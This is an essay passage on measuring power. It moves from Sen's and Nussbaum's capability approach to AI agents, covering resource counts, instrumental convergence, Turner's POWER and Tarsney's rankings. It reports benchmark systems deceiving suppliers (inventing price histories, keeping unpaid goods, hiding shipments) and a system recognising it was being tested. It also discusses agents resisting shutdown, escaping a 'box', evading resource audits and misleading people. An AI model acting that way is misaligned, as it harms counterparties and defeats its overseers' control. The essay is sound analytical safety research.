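Nadia's scores were given in advance, but each option in a real capability set is a combination of functionings, and scoring it requires deciding how much each functioning counts.

Suppose Ann still has £55 a week for food and bus trips, which cost her £5 each, but Ben, whose trips cost £10, has £85. Neither capability set now contains the other. Ben can eat properly every day and make five trips, which Ann can't afford. But she could spend all her money on eleven trips, which is more than he can afford.

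We can next choose a fixed weight and compare the best combinations Ann and Ben can each reach. Let a day of proper food be worth 1 and a trip be worth *w*. If *w* is below 7/6, Ben is better off, because his best combination is worth at least 7 + 5*w*. If *w* is above 7/6, Ann is better off, because she can make eleven trips, worth 11*w*. We can therefore compare them without knowing the exact weight. For example, if everyone agreed that a trip was worth no more than a day's food, we could conclude that Ben was better off.

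The calculation also shows that fixed weights can give an absurd result. Ann comes out ahead by spending nothing on food, but eleven bus trips are not much use to someone who is too hungry to enjoy them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some capabilities are complementary, so the value of one depends on whether a person has the others. A better formula would make trips worth less to someone who is not eating. Alternatively, one could require a minimum amount of food before counting any trips. If the minimum is seven days of food, Ben can make five trips and Ann four. At five days they can each make six, and at three days Ann can make eight and Ben seven. A minimum avoids the absurd result, but who is better off then depends on where it is set.

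### Nussbaum's list

Nussbaum's theory is built on minimum levels of this kind. She lists ten central human capabilities:

1. life
2. bodily health
3. bodily integrity
4. senses, imagination and thought
5. emotions
6. practical reason
7. affiliation
8. other species
9. play
10. control over one's environment

Nussbaum argues that a life without any one of the ten capabilities on her list falls short of human dignity, and that every government should guarantee each citizen at least a threshold level of all ten. She keeps the list abstract so that each country can work out the details to suit its own circumstances, and she says it is open to revision. She also thinks that people with different views of the good life could all endorse it, as Rawls hoped they would endorse his principles.

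Nussbaum does not assign weights to the ten capabilities, because she thinks they are incommensurable. More play cannot make up for a lack of bodily integrity. This makes it easy to identify an injustice, since it is enough that someone is below one threshold, but it makes other comparisons difficult. If one person falls short in health and another in education, we cannot tell from the list who is worse off, or whom a government should help if it can afford to help only one. Nussbaum also leaves open what justice requires once everyone is above all ten thresholds, so her theory would not distinguish between Ann and Ben if both had enough food and could get about well enough.

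### Sen and public reasoning

Sen refuses to endorse "one pre-determined canonical list of capabilities". He uses lists himself for particular purposes, such as studying poverty, but he thinks communities should choose and weigh capabilities through public discussion. Several philosophers make a related criticism of Nussbaum, that she leaves too little for citizens to decide. Rutger Claassen, another capability theorist, replies that they misunderstand what a philosopher's list is for, since a philosopher can offer one as a contribution to democratic debate without expecting to settle it.

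The main weakness of Sen's position is that he has never explained in detail how the public should choose weights. For a small project, the people affected could meet and agree on them. A whole country would need a voting procedure, and a majority might give little weight to capabilities that mainly matter to a minority, such as being able to get into buildings in a wheelchair. Other theorists suggest weighting each capability by how much it contributes to people's satisfaction with their lives. That would provide definite numbers, but it risks treating capabilities only as means to happiness, and people who have learned to expect little might give low weights to the things they lack.

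Sen does not think the discussion has to produce exact weights. In his 1979 lecture, he called the problem of combining basic capabilities into an index "a serious one". He expected broadly shared preferences to settle some comparisons, and thought a society would need conventions about relative importance to settle more, so the weights would differ between cultures. In later work he accepted that some comparisons might never be settled.

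An incomplete ranking can still be useful. We can judge that a starving prisoner is worse off than a well-fed citizen without specifying weights. Or suppose a city can spend a fixed sum on ramps, cheaper bus fares or a new fountain, and the fountain is worse than the ramps under every reasonable set of weights. The council can rule out the fountain even if it cannot rank the ramps against the fares. But it still has to spend the money, and if it cannot rank the remaining two options, it will need a vote or some other fair procedure to choose between them. Arrow's demand for a complete ranking and Pogge's complaint about benefit systems are strongest when such a choice has to be made.

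### Do primary goods avoid the problem?

A resourcist who counts more than one kind of resource also needs weights. Sen said in 1979 that making an index of capabilities was in many ways comparable to making one for Rawls's primary goods. A shopkeeper might earn £40,000 while a public official earns £30,000 but has powers and responsibilities that the shopkeeper lacks. Neither has more of everything, so a Rawlsian cannot say who is better off without deciding how much the powers of office are worth. Rawls reduces the difficulty by giving the basic liberties priority over economic gains. But even his simplest version, which counts only income and wealth, involves a choice of weights because it gives the other goods zero weight.

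Income makes options easy to compare when everyone faces the same prices, because a person with more income can buy everything that a person with less can buy, and more. The sets of goods people can buy can therefore be ranked without counting options or guessing at future tastes. But income is this convenient only because it leaves out what people can do with the goods they buy.

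## What does counting an AI agent's resources show about its power?

An AI agent's resources are a poor guide to its power unless we also know how well it can use them. An AI agent is a system that acts to achieve a goal, such as a language model that can send emails and make payments. Its resources might include money, energy, computing power, copies of itself, and access to accounts or machines. Many AI researchers expect agents to seek such resources because they help with almost any goal, and Rawls originally described primary goods in much the same way. Sen's objection to Rawls therefore applies to AI agents too, since agents with equal resources can differ greatly in what they can do with them.

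### Why almost any agent would want resources

In an early version of the argument, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) claims in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources, protect themselves and keep others from changing their goals. He calls these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless designers counteract them. He also expects such systems to use their resources efficiently, which a count of resources doesn't measure. An agent that learns to do the same work with half the electricity can do as much as if its supply had doubled, but the count stays the same.

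In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a more general form, known as instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to make paperclips could both use more money and computers. Power has little explicit role in Omohundro's and Bostrom's papers, as Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, but later writers have made it central.

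In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) loosely defines power as the type of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. His examples of useful things include money, material goods, computing power, infrastructure, energy, skilled labour and social influence. Unlike Rawls in his later work, Carlsmith has no ideal of citizenship to appeal to, so what belongs on his list depends on what is actually useful.

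Which resources are useful to an agent can vary a great deal between environments. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world containing blocks and ramps, where money would have been useless. The agents earned rewards only for hiding or finding, but they learned to take control of the objects. Hiders blocked the doors, seekers used ramps to get over the walls, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps away first. The hiders had no direct use for the ramps, but they gained by keeping them from the seekers.

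Carlsmith also suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. This differs from counting resources, because an agent can gain options without gaining resources, for instance when someone leaves a door unlocked. It also has the same difficulties as counting Nadia's jobs, where two terrible options made a town look better.

### A model of taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. It works as follows:

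- The universe is divided into *n* regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and the action and the region's present state *s*ᵢ determine its next state.
- The agent has a stock of resources, which it divides among the regions. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, though it can always do nothing.
- Actions can consume, preserve or produce resources. Whatever a region returns, together with anything the agent kept in reserve, becomes its stock for the next step.
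- When the agent stops, its utility is *U*₁(*s*₁) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ), the sum of what each region's final state is worth to it. It chooses the feasible plan with the highest total.

The agent is indifferent to a region if *U*ᵢ is the same whatever state that region is in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the idea of a "cheap lunch" to show when the agent will not leave such a region alone. A plan for a region is a cheap lunch if it gives back all the resources it uses and at some point yields new ones, as building solar panels might.

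They first prove that if the agent can carry out a cheap lunch using only resources that its best plan leaves idle, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region. Taking them sacrifices nothing the agent cares about. This shows only that the agent might take them, so to show that it must, let *u* be the best result it can get elsewhere without any resources from the region. If those resources would allow a result better than *u*, every best plan takes some of them.

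The region isn't safe even if the agent cares slightly about it. Suppose the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth at most Δ to the agent. If using the region's resources would improve the result elsewhere by more than Δ, every best plan still takes some of those resources.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn any bit, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Suppose there are two regions, 0000 and 1011, and the agent's score is the number of 1s in the first. If it uses only the first region, it can burn two bits and flip the other two, which leaves XX11 and a score of 2. The best plan is to burn all four bits in the second region, which leaves it as XXXX, and use the energy to flip every bit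 in the first, for a score of 4.

Now suppose each 1 left in the second region adds a quarter of a point. Leaving that region untouched gives 2.75 points, burning half of it gives 3.5, and burning all of it still gives 4. The agent has a reason to preserve the region, but a stronger reason to use it up.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent leaves a region alone only if it cares enough about the region's state or if taking the region's resources would use up more resources than it gained. Plentiful resources elsewhere don't change this. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore reject the suggestion that powerful AI systems would leave people alone because space contains so much more energy than the Earth. They also argue that a sufficiently powerful agent would trade with people only as long as trade brought in more than force.

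### What makes resources useful in the model

Extra resources can never hurt this agent, because it can leave them idle without penalty. In practice, extra resources can be a burden. For example, an agent that buys thousands of processors has to pay to store and power them, and the purchase may alert people who want to stop it.

The model also assumes that regions affect one another only through the resources they supply. Stripping one region therefore can't lead another to retaliate, unless the model represents the retaliation as a loss of resources. Tarsney objects that results based on such specific assumptions give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations. Thorstad criticises this and several related theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

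The model's most important assumption for measuring power is that the agent always finds the best feasible plan, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge no real system could do. Such an agent never wastes a resource or overlooks a use for one, so we cannot learn from the model how much two imperfect agents with equal resources might differ in power.

The theorems also compare an agent only with itself, with and without some additional resources. This comparison needs no weights, just as none are needed to compare two sets of options when one contains the other. If one agent has $1 million and no processors, and another has 1,000 processors and no money, the model provides no way to tell which has more power.

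Know-how can also be counted as a resource. Benson-Tilsen and Soares include technology among resources, meaning machines and techniques for turning some resources into others, much as Dworkin counts talents as personal resources. But to know how much a technique adds, we have to find out what the agent can do with it. The more broadly we define resources, the more counting them depends on studying what agents can achieve.

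### The vehicle fallacy

The political theorist Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), calls it the "vehicle fallacy" to treat the means of power as power itself. The philosopher Anthony Kenny had earlier distinguished a power from its "vehicle", the thing that gives its owner the power, in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975). Whisky can make people drunk because it contains alcohol, but the power to intoxicate is not itself an ingredient. Steven Lukes applies the point to politics in the second edition of *Power: A Radical View* (2005), observing that the United States had military superiority in Vietnam and in post-war Iraq but could not get its way.

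Scholars of international relations have met the same problem when trying to rank countries by population, wealth and weapons. David Baldwin argued in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that an asset useful for one purpose may be useless for another. Nuclear weapons, for example, may deter an invasion but are little help in a trade dispute. Joseph Nye stressed in *Bound to Lead* (1990) that countries also differ in "power conversion", the ability to turn resources into influence over others, much as some card players can win with poor hands.

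In Sen's terms, Nye's point is about something like a personal conversion factor, and Baldwin's is about the environment. Both matter for AI agents. A thousand copies of an agent add little to its power if there are only enough processors to run ten. Money adds little if the agent has no account to spend it from, just as Ben's income could not get him up the library steps.

Resources are still relevant despite the fallacy. If we know how much alcohol is in a bottle, we can predict its effects fairly well, because alcohol from any bottle works in much the same way. Similarly, an agent's resources are a good guide to its power to the extent that agents convert resources into power in a regular way.

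### Equal money, unequal results

The conversion of resources into results is not very regular among current AI systems. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from Andon Labs, a company that studies AI-run businesses, each system gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end.

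Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average results for five systems. Three of them also competed in four games, running vending machines at the same location.

| System | Final balance when running alone | Final balance when competing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
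| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

A count of their resources on the first day would have ranked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 equal, but GPT-6 Astra multiplied its money by 31 and Claude Opus 5.5 by about 18. Andon Labs attributes the best results to steady work throughout the year and to finding goods at low prices, through persistent bargaining or better suppliers. The gap could be much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000.

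The competitive games show how an agent's surroundings affect its results. GPT-6 Sol started with the same $500 and the same skill, but finished with 27% less money when it had rivals. Claude Opus 5.5 finished with only 12% less and moved ahead of Grok 4.7. There were only four games, so the change in order could easily be chance, but the general drop is to be expected when several machines compete for the same customers.

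Willingness to cheat also affects what a system gets for its money. Andon Labs found that all three systems in the competitive games deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. An honest system with the same skill might have ended the year with less money.

Low scores are therefore hard to interpret. In November 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had come only twelfth in the vending-machine test. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the system recognised the test and recalled the paper about it. It suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale prices. It may have been unable to do better, or it may have been able to but too suspicious to try, and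 its final balance does not show which.

Morriss also warns against equating power with what someone actually does, which he calls the "exercise fallacy." The $500 is a vehicle of the agent's power, and the final balance is a result of exercising that power. We want to know how well the agent could have done, which is different from both.

Even copies of one system can get very different results. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which introduced the original version of the test, found that every system had some runs that went badly wrong. Systems misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on tangents from which they rarely recovered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs but not all. Its resources and skill were the same each time, so knowing both would not have been enough to predict the outcome of a single run.

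A newer experiment, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, has AI systems think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three systems each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, having spent little on advertising. One business that sold nothing lost $18, while one with four sales lost $177. Ranking businesses by the money they have left favours those that hardly tried, at least over so short a period. Spending money on finding customers may leave a business better placed for the following month in ways its bank balance does not show.

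### Computing power buys more skill over time

The value of a resource also changes as methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, studied language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a level that took 8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to reach would take 10²⁵ two years later.

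A developer with a fixed number of processors can therefore train increasingly skilled models. But the developer may not become more powerful, because its rivals benefit from better methods too.

### Why count resources anyway?

The best reason to count resources is that people can observe, audit and limit them. Banks record payments, electricity companies meter supply, and data centres track how many processors a customer rents. Nobody has a comparable way to measure everything an agent could do. Rawls chose primary goods as his measure of advantage for a similar reason.

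Resource counts work best for comparing similar agents. Sen conceded this about people, and copies of one AI model with the same instructions and tools are more alike than any two people. If one copy has $500 to spend and another has $5,000, the second almost certainly has more options, though either might still do badly. The same reasoning applies when an agent's resources grow and nothing else about it changes.

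Unexpected growth in an agent's resources is a particularly useful warning. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. If it sent electricity to one town when it should supply two, the harm would be limited. He thinks the system would be much more dangerous if it tried to gain or keep power, by breaking into other computers to get more computing power or by resisting people's efforts to take it off the grid. An auditor could notice unexplained purchases or extra copies without understanding the system's goals. But Carlsmith also expects that such a system might hack or mislead people, and then some of what it controlled would be missing from the records.

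Limits on an agent's resources have to apply continuously. If a company gives an agent $500 and no further funds, the agent can still end up with more than $500, as the vending machines show. The company would also need to limit how much the agent can hold or spend later. Even then, an agent may achieve a lot with very little money if it can persuade people to help or finds an unprotected password.

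### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers already use resource counts to decide which AI developers to regulate. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same $500 million threshold.

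Training computation is a rough indicator of a model's skill, and revenue indicates whether a developer is large enough to bear the cost of compliance. Both are easier to measure than the risks, and a developer can estimate the computation before training begins. But better methods will let developers reach the same skill with less computation, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss models as skilled as those it once covered.

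Under the European law, the Commission can change the threshold as methods and hardware improve. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, including test results and the number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not pose such a risk. Regulators therefore use the count to decide which developers have to answer questions first, rather than as the final measure of risk.

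None of these thresholds measures the power of an AI agent. A model does not keep the computation used to train it, and the revenue belongs to its developer. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations might run as a single copy that can only answer questions, while a less skilled model below every threshold might run as thousands of copies with bank accounts and access to other companies' computers. To compare their power, one would have to know what each could bring about from its position.

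## Can power be measured as attainable value across many goals?

Researchers can measure an agent's power as attainable value across many goals, but they have to decide which goals to include and whether to assume that the agent always finds the best plan. Attainable value is the best expected result the agent could get for a given goal from its current position. A position that offers good results for most goals gives almost any agent an advantage.

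Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a formula for what they call POWER in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Like Sen, they compare positions by what someone could achieve from them, rather than by what that person holds there.

### States, actions and rewards

The formula comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its standard model has four parts:

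- A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. For a delivery robot, it might include the robot's location, its battery charge and whether the door is open.
- An *action* takes the agent from one state to the next, either with certainty or with some probability.
- A *reward function* gives each state a number for how good it is to spend one step there. It represents a goal. If the robot's goal is to wait by the door, that state has a high reward and the others have low ones.
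- A *discount rate*, γ, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is ½, a reward one step away counts half as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much.

The attainable value of a state *s* for a goal *R*, written *V*\*(*s*), is the discounted total of rewards that the agent would collect if it always acted in the best way for that goal. POWER is then

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over goals *R* of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

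The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the present state, because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The average requires a probability for each goal. In the simplest case, each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. It also makes POWER easy to interpret, as a weighted average of the rewards the agent could collect from the next step onwards. Apart from these adjustments, this is Arrow's method for Nadia's towns, which finds the best option for each possible taste and averages the scores.

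### A dead end and two rooms

Turner and colleagues illustrate POWER with a small world of eight states. It has a starting point, a dead end and two rooms, each with an entrance, a near place and a far place. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in the near or far place or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in the near place but must return there straight after visiting the far one. The agent can never leave the dead end, which can represent being switched off.

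Suppose γ is ½ and rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1.

1. In the dead end, the agent gets the same reward at every step. On average it is ½, so POWER is 0.5.
2. In the near place on the right, let *a* be the reward for staying and *b* the reward for the far place. The agent can have *a* at every step or *b* at every step, and it takes the higher. The higher of two such random numbers is ⅔ on average, so POWER is about 0.67.
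3. In the near place on the left, the agent stays if *a* is higher. If *b* is higher, it goes back and forth, collecting *b*, then *a*, then *b* again. The weights on successive steps are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so *b* gets ⅔ of the total weight and *a* gets ⅓. Whichever is higher, the result equals ⅔ of the higher reward plus ⅓ of *a*. The average is ⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ½, or about 0.61.

For example, if *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.8, the agent can average 0.8 on the right but only 0.67 on the left.

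The size of the gap depends on the discount rate. As γ approaches 1, POWER in the left room falls to 0.58, because the agent gives more weight to the times it will have to come back. As γ approaches 0, POWER in the left room rises to 0.67 and the two rooms tie, because almost nothing counts except the next step. The highest possible score in this world is 8/9, or 0.89, for an agent that could reach all eight states in one step and stay in any of them.

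### What replaces resources and conversion factors

Money, energy and processors do not appear in the formula. They can be part of a state's description, but they raise POWER only if they let the agent reach something better. A delivery robot with a full battery has more POWER than one with an empty battery if there are places to go. If both are behind a locked door that neither can open, the charge does not change where they can go. Turner and colleagues expect patient agents to accumulate resources, but they conjecture this rather than prove it.

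The transitions, which are the rules for what follows each action, represent some of what Sen calls conversion factors. In a model of Ann and Ben's town, Ann gets inside the library when she goes up to the door, but Ben is left on the pavement. A ramp would change that transition and raise Ben's POWER without changing his income. The transitions also include prices, laws and other people's behaviour, so a vending machine has less POWER if a rival opens next to it, even if its owner has as much money as before.

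POWER does not, however, account for skill, because its definition assumes that the agent always chooses the best sequence of actions. For Sen, what someone can do with a bicycle depends partly on whether she has learned to ride. In the vending-machine test, GPT-6 Astra did much better with its $500 than Claude Opus 5.5 did. But if both could send the same emails and set the same prices, they had the same POWER on the first day, so POWER misses the difference between them, as does a count of their money.

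### Allowing for limited skill

Turner and colleagues point out that there is some sequence of actions by which any reader of their paper would buy a winning lottery ticket. It would be odd to conclude that the reader has the power to win the lottery. In an appendix they therefore define a second version of the measure, which replaces the best policy with the best one the agent knows about. (A policy is a rule for what to do in each state.)

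They illustrate it with an agent that has an astronomical number of possible actions. From the start, half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half lead to end state 1 and half to end state 2. On the right, one action leads to end state 3, one leads to end state 4, and all the rest lead to end state 5. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will soon find states 1, 2 and 5, but will almost certainly never find 3 or 4. For a very patient agent, only the end state matters. With random rewards between 0 and 1, its scores at the start are as follows.

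| What the agent knows | End states it can choose between | POWER, allowing for skill |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | None | 0.50 |
| Everything except how to reach 3 and 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Everything | 5 | 0.83 |

The agent gains power by learning, even though its position and resources stay the same. Limited skill can also reverse the ranking of two branches. An agent that knows everything has more power on the right-hand branch (0.75) than on the left (0.67), because the right offers three end states and the left offers two. An agent that cannot find states 3 and 4 scores only 0.5 on the right, so it has more power on the left.

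Turner returned to the problem in *Power as Easily Exploitable Opportunities*, a talk posted under the screen name TurnTrout. If a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you, your POWER may still be high, because there is probably some strange series of twitches that would incapacitate everyone watching. But you have no way of finding it, so you are powerless in the ordinary sense. Turner proposes treating a person or an AI system as an algorithm that takes in a goal and a history of observations and produces a plan, then asking how well that algorithm would do, on average, across many goals.

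One audience member asked how to tell which plans an agent is able to find. Turner suggested limiting the data it receives or the time it spends searching, but had no clean answer. Another pointed out that a trained game-playing program has no obvious place to insert a different goal. This is less of a problem for today's language-model agents, which take their goals from written instructions. A tester could put the same agent in the same starting position many times, give it a different task each time and average the scores. The average would be a lower bound on what the agent could achieve, since an agent that suspected it was being tested might not try its hardest.

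A third listener asked whether an AI system confined to a "box" already has the power it would gain by escaping if it has thought of a good way out. Turner agreed that this is a big issue for measures based on optimal value. An agent that expects to escape has already counted what it will do outside, so it sees its power rise only when something surprises it, such as someone letting it out. For safety purposes the measure seems right about this case, because a system that has found a way out is more dangerous than one that hasn't.

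### The choice of goals

Averaging over goals requires deciding how likely each one is, and that decision can reverse a ranking. If the agent is certain to want only to be in the dead end, which is worth 1 to it while everything else is worth 0, POWER is 1 in the dead end and 0 in both rooms. If the agent instead has this goal with probability *q* and otherwise has random rewards as before, POWER is 0.5 + 0.5*q* in the dead end and ⅔ × (1 − *q*) in the right-hand room. The dead end still ranks first as long as *q* is above one in seven.

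A listener at Turner's talk asked whether power appears only if one picks a particular way of sampling goals. Turner replied that in a world with finitely many states, one can treat all states alike without knowing which goals are reasonable. A neutral way of sampling goals is less clear when the possible goals are not just rewards for a finite list of states.

A rough sample of goals may be enough for some purposes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a method that rewards an agent for finishing its task but penalises it for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks. The penalty is meant to prevent damage that nobody thought to forbid. Agents trained this way behaved cautiously in simple simulated worlds, even when the other tasks were random. But reducing damage is easier than ranking positions, because the method only has to detect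 large changes in what the agent can do.

Turner and colleagues have a more general answer for rankings. They take any reward function, consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, and count how many arrangements give each position more POWER. Suppose two of the eight states are worth 1 and the other six are worth 0. Of the 28 possible arrangements, the near place on the right has more POWER in 11, the near place on the left has more in 9, and they tie in the other 8.

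They prove that the right-hand room never loses such a vote to the left-hand room, whatever the starting rewards. Any arrangement that favours the left will favour the right if we swap the two rooms' rewards, because an agent on the right can do everything an agent on the left can, and can also stay in the far place. The same argument applies whenever one position's options contain a copy of another's. It covers probability distributions over goals as well as single goals.

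This requires less agreement than Foster's method does, because at least as many arrangements must favor a position as oppose it, but not all of them have to favor it. But the vote gives every arrangement equal weight, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real systems are more likely to have some goals than others. The vote also cannot rank positions unless the world has the right kind of symmetry. And since it compares two positions at a time, most arrangements could rank the dead end below the left-hand room, and most could rank the left-hand room below the right-hand one, without most of them doing both.

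The result also depends on how one divides the world into states. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing the dead end with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and the agent can stay in any of them, POWER there is 0.9, well above the score for either room. The reasoning of Turner and colleagues would imply that most agents should want to go there, and that one could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see hardly any difference between one sheep-counting state and another, it is also unclear why being switched off should count as just one state among many.

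A shop with 50 brands of washing liquid offers many options but little meaningful choice, and the same problem affects both POWER and the predictions people base on it. Turner and colleagues' measure improves on a plain count of options, because an option adds nothing for a goal it does not serve. But if the modeller gives every state an independent random reward, splitting one state into nine creates eight new things an agent might want, so someone has to decide which differences between states matter.

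### Ranking power without knowing the goals

Tarsney asks how far one can rank positions while knowing almost nothing about an agent's goals. In his framework, an agent moves through a branching tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. Each strategy produces a *lottery*, a list of the possible outcomes with their probabilities. The set of lotteries open to the agent corresponds to a capability set. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises its expected utility and that its goals are random in a weak sense: no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of preferences is impossible, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. He then defines four ways position A can give an agent more power than position B.

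| Relation | A gives more power than B if | An agent with random goals |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | Is more likely to choose A than B |
| Interiority | A extends B's lotteries in every direction | Is almost certain to choose A |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose A as B |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | Is more likely to choose A than B |

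Inclusion is the rule that ranked Colby at least as high as Ashby because Nadia could teach in both. If A offers every lottery that B does and more, inclusion guarantees only that A is at least as good as B for every goal, since the agent may not want the extra lotteries. Tarsney argues that survival increases power in this sense, because an agent that no longer exists has only one lottery left, and with some idealisation it could have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Free information doesn't reduce an agent's power, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

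Interiority is more demanding. Suppose an agent with $500 can make any one of three outcomes 60% likely, with the remaining probability split equally between the other two, and an agent with $5,000 can make any one of them 80% likely. The extra money then helps with every goal. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power increase an agent's power in this way, but he admits that the claim idealises quite a bit. If the money helped with only two of the three outcomes, an agent that wanted the third might have no use for it. In his framework, whether a resource is all-purpose therefore depends on what the agent can turn it into, as Sen would expect.

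Permuted inclusion ranks more pairs, because it ignores which particular outcomes an agent can bring about. But the additional options may not affect the agent's choice. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcome 1 a chance of ½ and outcome 2 a chance of ⅓. Going down offers two lotteries, one with chances of ⅓ and ½ and the other with chances of ⅙ and ⅔. Outcome 3 has a chance of ⅙ in every lottery. If we swap the labels of the first two outcomes, the lottery from going up becomes the first of the two from going down, so going down gives more power under permuted inclusion. Yet an agent will go down only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, and it is just as likely to prefer outcome 1. Only agents that would have gone down anyway prefer the extra lottery. Permuted interiority avoids this problem but ranks fewer pairs.

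None of the four relations ranks every pair of positions, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could do what he wants. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two. With four, it compares these positions:

- In the *veto* position, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three then have a chance of ⅓ each.
- In the *boost* position, the agent can raise one outcome to a chance of ½, and the other three have a chance of ⅙ each.

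An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and the rest worth 1, prefers the veto because it can rule out the bad outcome and guarantee a score of 1, whereas the boost gives it only ⅚. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the rest worth 0, prefers the boost, which gives it ½ instead of ⅓. If nearly all agents are easy to please, a random agent will almost certainly choose the veto, and if nearly all are hard to please, the boost. Tarsney's weak assumptions allow both possibilities, so they do not determine which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

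Averaging over goals produces a definite answer only because the modeller supplies the missing information by assuming how goals are distributed. If each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1, the veto and the boost are both worth exactly 0.6. The tie depends on that assumption, and a small change to it could make either one worth more.

Sen accepts this kind of incompleteness when he compares people. He can reduce it by setting aside preferences that nobody has reason to hold and by relying on public discussion to settle some of the weights. We can't use either method to learn what an unfamiliar AI system wants. Tarsney concludes that to go further, we need to know something about the process that gives a class of agents its goals.

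Even so, some comparisons are easy. For people, the clearest cases are often near the bottom, as with the starving prisoner, but Tarsney finds one at the top. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position could be better for any goal. Almost absolute power is almost as attractive. The gaps in the ranking may not matter much if future agents have a realistic chance of getting that much power, but they will matter a good deal if those agents live among many rivals, as people do, and have to give up some things to gain others.

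### Is it trivial that power is useful?

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power is the ability to pursue one's own ends effectively and without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. But this doesn't show that superintelligent machines would seek it, since free birthday candles are also useful and nobody predicts that such machines will hoard them. Gallow treats definitions based on having more options separately, and doubts that more options are always useful, because they take longer to consider and having more than other people may cause resentment.

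Tarsney replies that his theorems are simple but not empty. They imply that agents may accept a loss or a risk to gain power, and that in the case of interiority almost any agent will do so if the risk is small enough. They also bring survival, information and resources under one explanation.

Turner and colleagues show that the definition of POWER doesn't guarantee that seeking it is best. In one of their examples, going north lets an agent eventually reach any of three end states, while going north-east leads more directly to just two of them. With random rewards, POWER is 0.75 to the north and 0.67 to the north-east. But north-east is the better first move with probability ⅔, because the best end state is probably one of the two nearby ones, and going north would then be a detour.

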